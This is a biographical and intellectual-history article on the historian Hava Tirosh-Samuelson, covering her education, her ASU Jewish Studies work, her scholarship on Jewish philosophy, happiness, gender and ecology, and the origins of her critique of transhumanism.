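# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson: Her Career, Her Scholarship and Her Path to Criticizing Transhumanism

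## Who is Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, and how was she trained?

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (born 1950) is an Israeli-born historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University (ASU), where she directs Jewish Studies. She began as a specialist in medieval and Renaissance Jewish philosophy and later wrote on gender, ecology, and religion and science. Since the mid-2000s she has also been one of the main academic critics of transhumanism, the movement that advocates using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and finite intelligence.

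Tirosh-Samuelson calls herself an intellectual historian, someone who studies how ideas arise, spread and change in their historical settings. People interested in transhumanism read her work, though she is a medievalist, because religious thinkers argued about immortality, human perfection and the end of history many centuries before transhumanists began to hope for vastly longer lives and a final transformation of the species. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), she argued that transhumanists have taken over these religious themes in secular form and given technology a religious significance. If she is right, her knowledge of the older arguments helps her judge the newer ones, though it helps less if the resemblance is shallow.

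Her other early subject was Kabbalah, the main tradition of Jewish mysticism, which took shape in medieval Provence and Spain. Kabbalists often picture God's relation to the world as a diagram of ten nodes and 22 connecting lines. According to a note in ASU Jewish Studies' *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024), the nodes, called Sefirot, manifest God's attributes, and the lines carry divine energy to every level of reality. People draw that energy into the physical world by doing good deeds.

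Readers who look for her early work should search under another surname. She published it as Hava Tirosh-Rothschild.

### Education

She was born on Kibbutz Afikim, a collective settlement in northern Israel, and grew up in Israel. After school she served three years in the army, where she trained officers. She later told ASU News, in *It's 'the life of the mind' for ASU professor*, that this was when she first felt the pleasure of teaching.

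Tirosh-Samuelson's *Curriculum Vitae* is the best source for the dates that follow. In 1971 she entered the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she studied Jewish philosophy and Kabbalah in one department and Hebrew literature in another. She left in 1973 without a degree and finished her BA in religious studies at the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1974. That same year she returned to Jerusalem and entered the doctoral programme without taking a separate master's degree. While she worked on her thesis, she taught at Ben-Gurion University in Beersheba, at the Hebrew University's school for overseas students and at the Jerusalem campus of Hebrew Union College, the seminary of Reform Judaism. She received her PhD in 1978 with a dissertation, supervised by Shlomo Pines, on David ben Judah Messer Leon, an Italian Jewish philosopher and mystic of the early sixteenth century.

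### Shlomo Pines and his method

English readers know Pines (1908–1990) mostly for his 1963 translation of the *Guide of the Perplexed*, the chief philosophical work of the twelfth-century Jewish thinker Moses Maimonides. *Shlomo Pines* (Harvey, 2022) is a fuller and admiring portrait by an emeritus professor of Jewish thought at the Hebrew University, where Pines taught. Pines was born outside Paris and spent his childhood in Riga, Arkhangelsk, London and Berlin, learning languages along the way. He wrote his Berlin doctorate on atomism in medieval Islam. In 1940 he escaped from France with his wife and son on the last ship to leave Marseilles before the German invasion. He then worked in government offices in Jerusalem for over a decade, first with the British censor and later as an Iran specialist in Israel's foreign ministry. When the Hebrew University needed a new historian of Jewish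 philosophy in 1950, it offered the post to Georges Vajda of the Sorbonne, who replied in effect that the best man in the field already lived in Jerusalem. Pines started teaching there in 1952.

His approach rested on a point he made at a symposium in 1956, that most Jews belonged to the Greco-Roman cultural sphere in the early rabbinic period, to the Arabic one in the early Middle Ages, and to Christian Europe in the later Middle Ages. He asked why scholars still spoke of "Jewish culture" as one continuous thing. Some colleagues accused him of denying that Jewish culture existed, but he answered that he had questioned only whether it was a single whole across the centuries.

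A historian should therefore first read a Jewish philosopher against the philosophy of the surrounding culture, in the original language, and only then ask how that philosopher relates to earlier Jewish ones. Pines applied this rule to Maimonides in the introduction to his translation of the *Guide*. He gave fourteen pages to Alfarabi, ten to Avicenna, five to Ibn Bājja and fifteen to Averroes, all Muslim followers of Aristotle, and two pages to three earlier Jewish thinkers combined. Maimonides's own citations explain these proportions. He names no Jewish philosopher later than the Talmud in the *Guide*, but names Alfarabi and Ibn Bājja six times each.

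Maimonides is an easy case, since nobody doubts that he read Aristotle's Arabic commentators. Pines also applied the rule to harder cases. He showed that the poet Judah Halevi, whom scholars had often described as drawing only on Jewish tradition, borrowed major terms from Muslim authors, and that even Halevi's language for the exalted status of the Jewish people makes proper sense only in light of Shiite theology. Ḥasdai Crescas, a critic of Aristotle who died around 1410, had a similar reputation. Pines found close affinities between his physics and that of Nicole Oresme and other Christian scholars at the University of Paris.

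This was a demanding school for a doctoral student. To write about an Italian Jew of the Renaissance on Pines's principles, she would have needed the Latin philosophy of Italian Christians as much as the Hebrew texts. She could not treat Judaism as having a fixed essence to defend, because Pines declined to define one. He differed here from his colleague Gershom Scholem, the founder of the modern study of Kabbalah, who saw a clear continuity in Jewish history. Pines also distrusted large theories, and liked to say that a scholar's task was to destroy old theories and not to invent new ones.

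Pines also gave his students a good deal of freedom. Eliezer Schweid, one of his first students, had come to the Hebrew University in 1953 hoping that the classical sources would support his Zionism. Scholem and the historian Yitsḥak Baer suited him, but Pines, who seemed driven only by curiosity, baffled him. Schweid still chose Pines as his supervisor because he thought only Pines would leave him free to write the thesis he wanted.

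Tirosh-Samuelson's early work fits the method well. In 1986 she published an article on how medieval Jewish philosophers used Maimonides and the Christian theologian Thomas Aquinas together, and the next year she gave a lecture on interpreting Maimonides with the help of Aquinas. Both applied Pines's rule to Christian Europe. She was also interested in how philosophers and kabbalists interacted within Judaism, and her dissertation presented the two traditions as complementary.

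### Posts in the United States

She came to the United States in 1977. According to her CV, she was an instructor in Judaic studies at the University of Cincinnati from 1978 to 1980 and an instructor at the New York campus of Hebrew Union College from 1980 to 1982, though ASU News gives Columbia University as her first American employer. She was an assistant professor of history at Columbia from 1982 to 1988, then spent three years in the religion department at Emory University in Atlanta. In 1991 she moved to Indiana University, where she became associate professor of religious studies. Her first book, on Messer Leon, came out that year and won a prize from the Hebrew University's Institute of Jewish Studies for the best work in Jewish history.

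Her doctorate was in philosophy, but by then she had worked in departments of Judaic studies, history and religion. She has said that these moves taught her early not to refuse a new topic or discipline. That plausibly explains why her later work moved so far from Renaissance Italy, though many scholars of Jewish thought move between departments simply because few universities have one for the subject.

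ASU hired her in 1999 as an associate professor of history and promoted her to full professor in 2004. She spent the spring of 2006 as a visiting fellow at Wolfson College, Oxford. In 2008 she became director of Jewish Studies and the Irving and Miriam Lowe Professor of Modern Judaism. In November 2017 the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, named her a Regents Professor, an honour for outstanding achievement in a scholar's field.

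### The 1998 address

Shortly before moving to Arizona, Tirosh-Samuelson took a public position on what scholars of Jewish Studies owe to people outside the university. She did so at the December 1998 conference of the Association for Jewish Studies, the field's professional body in North America. Her CV lists a plenary address there titled "The State of Israel and Jewish Studies Around the World", and the *Chronicle of Higher Education* printed an excerpt the following February.

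ASU News calls the address a keynote, which probably overstates it. In the Association for Jewish Studies' *Thirtieth Annual Conference Program* (1998), the plenary session with that title is a panel discussion with four other speakers. The programme lists her only as chair of a session on Kabbalah, and it lists the historian Natalie Zemon Davis as the distinguished lecturer. The association prepared the programme in September, so she most likely joined the panel later.

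In 2018 she restated her argument to ASU News, saying that intellectual life affects culture and that what scholars think therefore has social consequences. In her view, thinking in the privacy of an office is only part of their job, and they are also obliged to teach and take part in the community beyond the campus. She did this herself from 1990 to 2000, teaching Jewish history, philosophy and mysticism for the Wexner Heritage Foundation, which runs courses for Jewish community leaders. She taught in cities from Miami to Cleveland and at summer retreats in Colorado and Utah.

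By her account, the address drew a lot of criticism from opponents who held that civic engagement threatened scholarly objectivity. She named none of them and was looking back over twenty years, but the objection is easy to believe because it is as old as the association. According to The Forward, 47 people, including nearly every professor of Jewish Studies in the country, attended the founding meeting at Brandeis University in 1969 and debated whether the field's mission was to promote Jewish identity or to do genuine scholarship. A professor who worried about that in 1969 could take a call for engagement as an invitation to become a communal spokesman.

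Pines's example could support either side. He studied texts out of curiosity, not to serve a cause, and in that respect his student was moving away from him. Yet teaching the public what one has found does not by itself distort the findings. The danger comes earlier, if a scholar starts choosing questions to suit an audience or a donor. Tirosh-Samuelson believes that events vindicated her, because Michael Crow, who came to ASU in 2002, made "social embeddedness" part of the university's purpose, and other universities took up civic learning. Those changes show that her view became respectable, but they do little to resolve the worry about objectivity.

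### Building Jewish Studies at ASU

The directorship gave her a chance to put the idea into practice. Joel Gereboff, the chair of religious studies, had been filling in since Jack Kugelmass left the post in 2005. When she took over on 16 August 2008, she wanted to develop subjects including Judaism and science, Judaism and environmentalism, and Jewish history as global history, according to ASU News' *Tirosh-Samuelson to become director of Jewish Studies*. She also wanted a Jewish perspective in the teaching of law, politics and film as well as history and religion. She was already leading a research project on transhumanism, and she defended combining it with Jewish studies by arguing that both fields require work across disciplines.

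The Center for Jewish Studies opened in 2009, and a bachelor's degree in Jewish Studies followed in 2010. Tirosh-Samuelson also set up a dissertation award named after the historian Salo Baron, and for three years the centre offered a certificate in adult Jewish learning in the Phoenix area. In 2017 it gained an endowment for teaching about the Holocaust and genocide. Her calendar from the centre's first year lists outreach talks on Kabbalah at a synagogue in Scottsdale, on environmentalism to a Jewish group at a retirement community in Mesa, and on transhumanism to a women's club for retired faculty.

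By 2023 the centre ran a full public programme, with lectures on the ancient historian Josephus, recitals of music by Jewish composers of the Holocaust era and an annual conference on Judaism, science and medicine. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel. Israel responded militarily, and there were protests on campuses across the United States, including ASU's. The centre held its first event on the subject on 30 October, a lecture by Victor Peskin of ASU on why Israeli-Palestinian peace efforts had failed. On 9 November Tirosh-Samuelson sat on a panel about how to talk about the war, organised by her centre with ASU's Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict and its Center for the Muslim Experience in the United States. Three days later Arieh Saposnik of Ben-Gurion University spoke on the origins of Zionism.

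She also looked for programs that would last longer than single lectures. With a grant from the Israel Institute, the centre brought in Adam Hefetz, a historian from the University of Haifa, to teach four courses in 2024–25 on Zionism, Israeli politics and the modern Middle East. It also scheduled public interviews for September 2024 with three Israeli scholars about their country's political and spiritual crisis. ASU Jewish Studies announced that the questions would include whether Israel was interested in peace with the Palestinians at all, and how a messianic reading of Judaism conflicts with democracy.

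These choices bear on the old argument about objectivity. Gifts from local families and foundations pay for much of the centre's work, and defenders of detachment are uneasy about that kind of closeness to a community. A programme meant to comfort its supporters would probably have avoided the question about peace, and might not have shared a platform with the centre for Muslim experience. It is harder to tell how audiences received the programme, since the published praise comes from the university itself. In August 2024 ASU's College of Liberal Arts and Sciences gave her its Gary Krahenbuhl Difference Maker Award, an annual prize for a faculty member. Jeffery Cohen, the dean of humanities, credited her with bringing historical knowledge to a wide public when emotional reactions had split communities. ASU News' *Jewish studies director recognized for offering leadership in difficult times*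 lists her titles at the time as Regents Professor of history, Lowe Professor of Modern Judaism and director of Jewish Studies, and ASU's directory of experts lists the same three.

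## What did she contribute to the study of Jewish philosophy, gender and ecology?

Tirosh-Samuelson's scholarship began with her dissertation on David ben Judah Messer Leon, an Italian rabbi who was born in Venice around 1470 and died around 1526 in Salonica, in the Ottoman Empire. His father Judah, a physician and philosopher, wanted students to master both rabbinic learning and the subjects taught at Italian universities. David attended his father's school, received a rabbinical diploma at eighteen, studied further in Padua and Florence, and practised medicine. He defended the secular disciplines and the Renaissance humanities as a proper part of Jewish education.

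### Philosophy and mysticism in one man

Tirosh-Samuelson argued in her dissertation that medieval Jewish philosophy and Kabbalah influenced each other, even though the philosophers insisted that God is absolutely one and the kabbalists described a divine life that unfolds in ten Sefirot. Messer Leon is a good test of this argument because he worked in both traditions.

Her CV lists an article from 1982–83 on his view that the Sefirot are the essence of God. Kabbalists had long disagreed about whether the Sefirot are God's own essence or instruments through which God acts. The first view is risky for a monotheist because it seems to put ten things inside a God who is one. A kabbalist who accepts it needs to explain how a single being can have many attributes, a problem philosophers had worked on for centuries.

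She developed the case at book length in *Between Worlds* (1991). In her account, Messer Leon combined Kabbalah with philosophy, and Renaissance humanism with Thomism, the school of Thomas Aquinas. He also borrowed the strategies of Christian theologians to explain Judaism. The book follows him from Italy to the Ottoman Empire and examines how Jewish culture changed with the move.

Specialists liked the book's breadth. Benjamin Gampel of the Jewish Theological Seminary thought she knew both history and philosophy well, a combination he called rare, and he read the book as a history of Italian and Ottoman Jewry as well as a biography. David Ruderman of Yale singled out her account of how Maimonides still influenced Jews in this period and how they reshaped his positions to meet new needs. Her publisher printed these endorsements, so they are a poor guide to the book's weaknesses.

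One man's example shows that the combination was possible but not that it was common, so she needed the wider survey of philosophy and Kabbalah from 1200 to 1600 that she published in 2003. In *Nature in the Sources of Judaism* (2001), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, she wrote that the two traditions flourished side by side and enriched each other but held quite different ideas of nature. Philosophers looked for regular laws, while Kabbalists treated the world as a text made of Hebrew letters, which an initiate could decode and even manipulate.

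### Happiness as flourishing

In the 1990s she published several essays on what Jewish philosophers of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries considered the final goal of human life. These essays led to her largest book, *Happiness in Premodern Judaism* (2003), which is about 600 pages long and covers the period from antiquity to the seventeenth century.

Tirosh-Samuelson argues that the rabbis understood Judaism mainly as a prescription for happiness. Daniel Frank (2004) opened his review of the book in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy* with a story about the German Jewish philosopher Hermann Cohen. When a younger colleague tried to persuade Cohen that Zionism would give Jews a normal life, he replied, "So the gang now wants to be happy, does it?" Cohen was a follower of Kant, for whom morality is a matter of duty, and Tirosh-Samuelson argues that premodern Jewish thinkers were nothing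 like this.

Her claim depends on Aristotle's concept of happiness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which translators often render as "flourishing". On this view, happiness is a whole life of doing well what is distinctively human, so a person can be in a good mood without being happy. Because reason distinguishes humans, flourishing requires virtues of character, such as courage and moderation, which keep the appetites in order. It also requires virtues of intellect, and the highest human activity is contemplating the truth.

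Jewish readers of Aristotle had to explain what the Torah adds to his ethics, since his good man follows no revealed law. Maimonides answered that the commandments train character and keep society in order, which frees people to pursue knowledge of God, which he considered the highest perfection. On this view, life under the Torah is the route to flourishing. Tirosh-Samuelson treats Maimonides and his followers as the high point of this fusion of Greek and Jewish ideas.

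His answer makes it doubtful that a pious person with no philosophy can flourish. In a parable near the end of the *Guide*, Maimonides compares God to a ruler in a palace. Ignorant people who keep the commandments are walking towards the palace but have never seen it. Legal scholars who accept true beliefs on authority walk around the outside looking for the gate. Only those who reason about the foundations of religion get in. Ḥasdai Crescas rejected this view. He held that the goal of life is the love of God, which people can reach by keeping the commandments, even without philosophy, and that the soul's survival does not depend on what it has understood.

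Tirosh-Samuelson does not call Crescas an opponent of philosophy, though many readers would. Frank praises her clarity on this point, since Crescas attacked Maimonides's physics, metaphysics and ethics as rigorously as any philosopher would. Crescas and Maimonides both thought that human life has a goal and that reaching it makes a person flourish, but they disagreed about what the goal is. This is good evidence for her claim that even the bitter controversies over Maimonides were arguments about happiness.

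The claim is strongest from the Middle Ages onward, when Jewish philosophers had read Aristotle or his Arabic commentators and used his terms. It is weaker for the rabbis of the Talmud. They said a great deal about how to live, but a historian who calls this a theory of flourishing is describing it in terms they did not use, and could describe almost any detailed guide to living well the same way.

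Frank had a different reservation, that Tirosh-Samuelson writes as a historian who presents what people thought without judging whether they were right. He saw this as a lost opportunity, but added that it would be churlish to complain given her enormous erudition. She later made such judgments, using flourishing as a standard against transhumanism. Other scholars have continued the historical research, including Yehuda Halper, who edited the collection *The Pursuit of Happiness in Medieval Jewish and Islamic Thought* (2021).

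### Gender and the philosophers

In February 2001 Tirosh-Samuelson held a conference at ASU on women in Jewish philosophy, and she edited the resulting book, *Women and Gender in Jewish Philosophy* (2004). Its 13 essays, all by Jewish women trained in philosophy, cover thinkers from Philo in first-century Alexandria to Emmanuel Levinas in twentieth-century France. They share the claim that any analysis of Jewish philosophy that ignores gender is inadequate.

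According to its publisher, the volume was the first to read Jewish philosophy systematically through feminist thought. Feminism had already reached Jewish theology, most prominently in Judith Plaskow's *Standing Again at Sinai* (1990), which Tirosh-Samuelson reviewed in Hebrew the following year. If the philosophers are right, concepts that look neutral, such as reason and human perfection, carry assumptions about men and women, and adding forgotten women to the reading list is not enough.

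Tirosh-Samuelson devoted a 2011 essay to gender and the pursuit of happiness in Maimonides's thought. In the *Guide*, Maimonides reports that Plato called form male and matter female. He also likens matter to the married harlot in the Book of Proverbs, because it always seeks another form. In his view, people flourish when the intellect, which is their form, rules the appetites of the body, which is their matter. A feminist reader will ask whether Maimonides thought women were closer to matter, and so further from happiness, a question that readers miss if they treat the male and female labels as ornament.

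In his law code, Maimonides tells fathers not to teach their daughters Torah, on the ground that most women's minds are not suited to study. Yet in the *Guide* he says that Miriam, like Moses and Aaron, died in the intense love of God that comes with knowing him, which is the highest state Maimonides recognises. He apparently believed that a woman could reach perfection, but he supported rules that kept nearly all women from trying. A full account of his view of happiness has to include both, so the volume's claim holds for his ethics. It is less clear that it holds for every topic in Jewish philosophy, such as the proofs that the world had a beginning.

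### The Library of Contemporary Jewish Philosophers

Although most of this work concerned thinkers of the past, in 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson began a series on living philosophers, the *Library of Contemporary Jewish Philosophers*. The Dutch publisher Brill issued it in 21 volumes from 2013 to 2018. Each of the first 20 deals with one thinker and includes an interview that she edited. She told ASU News that she saw the series as a legacy project, a snapshot of Jewish thought in the second half of the twentieth century. She hoped it would draw Jews and non-Jews into the questions these philosophers had raised.

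She took a broad view of who counts as a philosopher. The series includes J. David Bleich, an Orthodox authority on Jewish law; Eugene Borowitz, a Reform theologian; Moshe Idel, a historian of Kabbalah; and Plaskow. Only two of the 20 are women, Plaskow and Tamar Ross, a small number for an editor who had argued that gender belongs at the centre of the field. The imbalance may mostly reflect who held the senior posts in that generation.

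One of the 20 was Jonathan Sacks, Britain's chief rabbi from 1991 to 2013, and a later essay on him gives an idea of what she valued in these thinkers. Tirosh-Samuelson (2023) presents Sacks as addressing universal problems from a particular tradition without apologising for it. He held that science explains how things work, that religion explains what those things mean, and that a full human life needs both. She calls him a post-secular thinker, meaning that he brought religion openly into public life when many people expected it to stay private. She also acknowledges the limits of his work, noting that he wrote only one book directly about science and religion and did not engage with the main scholars in that field.

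The contributors to the last volume, *The Future of Jewish Philosophy* (2018), which contains 17 essays, disagree about what Jewish philosophy is. Tirosh-Samuelson treats it as a cultural practice, Steven Kepnes calls for it to return to philosophy, and Paul Nahme questions whether it has a future at all. It is harder to judge whether the series reached non-Jews, as hoped. Nearly all the reviews of the series that she lists appeared in Jewish periodicals, with the *Journal of Religion* the main exception.

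### Creation, revelation and the land

Her work on ecology started from a 1967 accusation by the historian Lynn White Jr., who blamed the environmental crisis on the Judeo-Christian belief that God had put humans above nature and told them to "subdue" the earth. Christian thinkers replied at length. Jewish thinkers also replied, but the subject stayed marginal. In her *Daedalus* essay, Tirosh-Samuelson explained that after the Holocaust most Jewish thinkers cared more about the survival of the Jewish people.

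She rejected White's charge in that essay but also warned against assuming that Judaism is "environmentally correct". She finds a tension between two central Jewish beliefs, that God created the world and that God revealed his will in the Torah.

Belief in creation encourages reverence for nature. The world belongs to God, so people may not treat it as their property. In one rabbinic story God shows the first human the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it. Humans alone bear God's image, and Tirosh-Samuelson reads this as a duty of stewardship over the rest of creation. But the biblical ideal of creation is order, with the cultivated field as its model, and she finds no love of wilderness in the Bible.

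Belief in revelation, by contrast, makes the Torah the proper object of a Jew's love and attention. In the Mishnah, the rabbinic law code of about 200 CE, Rabbi Jacob teaches that if a man studying as he walks along the road stops to admire a fine tree or field, it is, according to Scripture, as though he had committed a grave sin.

The commandments connect the two beliefs. In rabbinic thought the world is good but not yet holy, and people make it holy by what they do. They say a blessing before they eat, and skipping it is a kind of theft from God. In the land of Israel, farmers are God's tenants. Every seventh year they must let the land lie fallow and leave what grows there to the poor and the wild animals, and creditors must cancel debts. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks this link between care for the land and justice for the poor is the most distinctive part of the Jewish approach.

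The rule that Jewish environmentalists cite most often is *bal tashḥit*, "do not destroy". It comes from Deuteronomy, which allows an army besieging a town to eat from the trees but forbids it to cut them down. The rabbis extended the ban to destroying anything people might find useful. Tirosh-Samuelson concedes that the law puts human needs first but thinks it can support conservation, recycling and limits on consumption.

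She disagrees with secular environmentalists mostly about the place of human beings. Some of them hold that all living things have equal standing, and she regards this "biocentrism" as a form of paganism that ends in the worship of nature. She accepts that people must sometimes harm individual animals, but says they have a duty to keep species alive. She bases this duty on the covenant with God, not on any rights of animals, soil or water. She also argues that a Jewish ethic can't simply call for zero population growth, because Genesis commands people to have children and the Holocaust made the command more urgent.

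She also brought her knowledge of Kabbalah to the subject, and it makes her less hopeful than some activists. Jews who want a greener religion often turn to the mystics and to Hasidism, the mystical revival of the eighteenth century, which taught that every material thing holds a divine spark. Tirosh-Samuelson replies that kabbalists who read nature as a text had little reason to study actual plants and animals, and that the Hasidic masters wanted to release the sparks from matter, which is a poor basis for protecting it. She returned to the kabbalists' approach in *Judaism and Ecology* (2002), a Harvard volume she edited with 21 contributors. She intended it to supply a theology of nature and a systematic philosophical study of the sources, both of which the Jewish environmental movement lacked.

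### Can old texts yield a modern ethic?

An obvious objection to this kind of work is that people who already care about the environment search the sources for helpful verses and explain away the others. Tirosh-Samuelson raised this objection herself against some Jewish environmentalists, who read "be fruitful and multiply" as an instruction to reach the largest population that the earth can sustain and then stop. She said this reading came from their environmentalism rather than from the text.

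Her own argument is open to the same reply. The covenant she describes concerns one people and one land, and the fallow year is a law for farmers in Israel. She gets an ethic for the whole planet by extending the covenant to all humanity and the whole earth, which the verses do not require. In her defence, the rabbis did something similar when they turned a rule about trees in wartime into a general ban on waste. Extending old laws to new cases is a normal Jewish practice, and she says openly when she does it.

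Other writers see less of a problem. In *What's Jewish about Jewish Environmentalism?* (2009), Alon Tal considers the Mishnah's warning about the tree and the field, and the possibility that Jewish sources contain little about the environment. He notes that Joseph Telushkin's popular 519-page book of Jewish values has nothing on the subject beyond a couple of paragraphs about farm animals. Tal still concludes that, on balance, Judaism and environmentalism are largely synonymous. Tirosh-Samuelson's position is easier to defend, because a tradition can contain many verses in favour of protecting nature and still rank study above it.

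In *Judaism and Nature* (2024), Mara Benjamin of Mount Holyoke College questions the modern habit of dividing reality into humans and nature, a division many Jews assume their tradition supports. If the ancient texts do not divide the world this way, then a search for the Jewish view of nature starts with the wrong question. Tirosh-Samuelson's history partly supports this point, since she found that the Hebrew word for nature as an abstract concept appears only in the medieval philosophers and kabbalists. In *There Is No "Away"* (2022), Benjamin starts from the ecological fact that all matter stays within the earth's ecosystem, which she treats as a challenge to Jewish monotheism. Tirosh-Samuelson instead takes belief in a creator beyond nature as fixed and asks what environmental ethic is compatible with it.

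### Responsibility and "earthly spirituality"

Her third monograph, *Religion and Environment: The Case of Judaism* (2020), came out of a 2016 conference on religion and science at Goshen College in Indiana, according to her CV. Responsibility, a term closely associated with the German-born Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas, became the main theme of the essays she wrote around the same time. She also relied on Martin Buber, who distinguished between treating something as an "It" to use and meeting it as a "Thou". In 2001, she had suggested that people might slow the damage to their surroundings by treating them as a Thou. In a talk on *Buber and the Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*, she made the stronger claim that the ecological crisis arises from I-It relations, and she linked Buber's alternative to the feminist ethics of care.

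Buber's idea doesn't fully fit her earlier position. She had argued that people's duties to other species come from their covenant with God, whereas a Thou has a claim on people in its own right. Buber thought that a person meets God through every particular Thou, so a reader who accepts this can hold both views.

More recently she has studied Jewish environmentalism as a movement. In *Jewish Hermeneutics of Nature*, an essay in memory of the environmentalist rabbi Ellen Bernstein, Tirosh-Samuelson (2025) traces the movement's rise in the United States to the 1970s and the reaction to White. She describes official statements by the main denominations, new theologies, activist groups and academic research. She notes that the activists argue that Judaism and environmentalism are fully compatible, a view she had declined to endorse in 2001.

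The fullest version is *Jewish Environmentalism in the Post-Secular Age*, which Routledge published in June 2026, almost six years after she had expected to deliver the manuscript. She treats Jewish environmentalism as an example of post-secularism, a condition in which religion has not faded as expected and mixes with secular ideas in new forms. She argues that science and technology helped make many Jews secular, and that environmentalism has since led some of them to regard nature as sacred again. Tirosh-Samuelson follows left-wing "radical Jews" who became religious progressives and began to promote Judaism's ecological wisdom. Separate chapters cover feminist versions of "earth-based Judaism" and Zionism's relation to the land.

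The subtitle, *Earthly Spirituality*, shows how much the subject has changed since 2001, when she warned that reverence for nature could turn into idolatry. A historian can describe people who make nature sacred without joining them. But the movement she now documents has moved partway towards the outlook she once called pagan. By her earlier standard, it counts as Jewish only if its members still believe in a creator who stands above the earth.

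## How did a historian of Jewish thought come to study transhumanism?

Tirosh-Samuelson came to transhumanism through the academic field of religion and science, which studies how religious and scientific ideas have affected each other. She described her entry into that field in an essay, *Judaism and the Dialogue of Religion and Science* (2018), and in a public talk in Berkeley, California, *Judaism and the Science-and-Religion Dialogue*. The organisers introduced the talk by asking how a secular Zionist woman from a kibbutz had ended up in the field. She said that few Jews took an interest in it, but she thought it could enrich Jewish philosophy and that Judaism had something distinctive to offer in return.

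Her first event at ASU on the theme was a symposium on 18 April 2001 titled "Are Humans Changing Human Nature; If So, Should They?" The following year she joined the board of the Metanexus Institute, a Philadelphia organisation that promotes dialogue between religion and science. In 2004 she held a conference on Jewish responses to evolution with the historians Geoffrey Cantor and Marc Swetlitz, who edited the resulting book, *Jewish Tradition and the Challenge of Darwinism* (2006).

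Around the same time she started a faculty seminar called "Being Human: Science, Religion, Technology, and Law", which her CV first lists for 2004–05. It grew to 22 members from departments as different as physics, law and religious studies. The members spent the second year listed in her CV on suffering and the human good, then turned to transhumanism.

### The reply to John Caiazza

*Zygon*, the field's main journal, published her reply to an essay by John Caiazza in March 2005. Caiazza had argued that today's technological culture is the latest stage of a conflict between science and religion that began with Tertullian, the third-century Christian writer who asked what Athens had to do with Jerusalem. Tirosh-Samuelson (2005) answered in *Rethinking the Past and Anticipating the Future of Religion and Science* that no such permanent conflict existed. In her reading, Tertullian used the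 rhetoric of the pagan schools to contrast two systems of education, each with its own sacred or classical texts. Medieval Jewish and Muslim philosophers considered the study of nature a religious duty.

Her best example is an apparent act of repression, the bishop of Paris's condemnation in 1277 of 219 propositions associated with Aristotle's natural philosophy. Twenty-seven of them denied that a vacuum or other worlds were possible, which seemed to limit God's power. Once scholars had to accept that God could create a vacuum, they began to ask how bodies would move in one. Those questions weakened Aristotle's physics and helped prepare the way for the scientific revolution. The example shows that theology could stimulate science, whether or not the bishop intended it.

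The end of the reply is closer to her later work. Caiazza thought technology was pushing religion aside. Tirosh-Samuelson responded by pointing to an Orthodox group in Brooklyn that sold a searchable library of 560 Jewish books on CD-ROM. She wrote that technology was neutral and could serve religious or secular ends. She worried more that people would lose the habit of reasoning without a machine, and that they would stop feeling responsible for people they hurt online because they never met them face to face. She credited Hans Jonas with recognizing, in the late 1970s, the problem of how to cultivate responsibility in a technological age.

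### Hans Jonas

Jonas (1903–1993) studied with Martin Heidegger in Germany, left when the Nazis came to power, and later taught for many years at the New School in New York. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he based a philosophy of nature on metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism survives only by continually replacing its matter with matter from outside. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a stake in its own existence, and that value therefore enters the world with life. He thought this depended on mortality, because a being that could not die would have nothing to affirm by staying alive.

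Jonas turned to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Older moral theories dealt mostly with what people do to their contemporaries, since human power reached little further. Modern technology can harm the whole living world and people who are not yet born. He therefore proposed a new duty to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue on earth. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast. One objection is that refusing a technology can also be risky, for instance when it might have prevented a disease.

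He also wrote about genetic engineering. In *Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism* (2007), an essay for Metanexus, Tirosh-Samuelson summarised his reasons for opposing genetic changes that pass to later generations. He argued that these changes are irreversible, that their effects spread widely, and that in practice no firm line separates curing a disease from enhancing a trait. Removing "bad" genes from the whole population could destroy variety that the species may need. People who want to improve on nature also have no standard for improvement, since they can no longer appeal to nature for one.

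Tirosh-Samuelson wrote in the same essay that these reservations "deeply" resonated with her, and that nobody had understood the destructive power of utopian thinking better than Jonas. He was still among her main sources in 2023, when she lectured at the University of Notre Dame on contemporary technology and the Jewish philosophers Jonas, Buber, Levinas and Sacks. These statements show that she agrees with him, but not that reading him led her to transhumanism, although the dates would fit.

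In November 2005 she held an international conference at ASU on Jonas and Judaism, with $22,000 from the John Templeton Foundation. She and Christian Wiese edited the resulting volume, *The Legacy of Hans Jonas* (2008). Her project on transhumanism began six months after the conference.

### "Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism"

The project ran from 2006 to 2010 on a $350,000 Templeton grant, which Metanexus administered as part of the Templeton Research Lectures. Tirosh-Samuelson chose the word "Facing" in its title to refer to Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a claim on us that no general description can capture.

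The proposal, which Metanexus put on its website, gave each of the four years a theme and a hypothesis:

- **Human nature:** transhumanists and evolutionary psychologists disagree largely because neither side is clear about what "human nature" means.
- **Society and law:** enhancement could increase inequality and undermine equality of opportunity.
- **The environment:** genetic engineering would worsen the ecological crisis and alienate people from nature.
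- **Eschatology:** transhumanism is a secular version of religious teaching about the end of history, and scholars should compare it with the utopian hopes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

The project followed this plan only at first. The visiting fellows for 2006–07 were Leda Cosmides and John Tooby of the University of California, Santa Barbara, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They hold that natural selection built the human mind out of specialised mechanisms that all healthy people share, so human nature is much less malleable than transhumanists suppose. At a workshop in April 2007, Tooby said he had little objection to transhumanists who only wanted science to keep improving life, as it had with antibiotics. But he objected to predictions that the human species would be transformed, and warned against confusing evolution with progress, since evolution also produced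 infanticide. Sander van der Leeuw, an ASU anthropologist, thought humanity had already gone through deeper revolutions, such as the rise of towns.

Some of Tirosh-Samuelson's colleagues considered the transhumanist vision of the future merely silly, but she disagreed. By the end of the first year, the seminar had decided to concentrate on transhumanism as a social movement and on the forces that produced it, which suited a historian of ideas better than a dispute about genes and brains.

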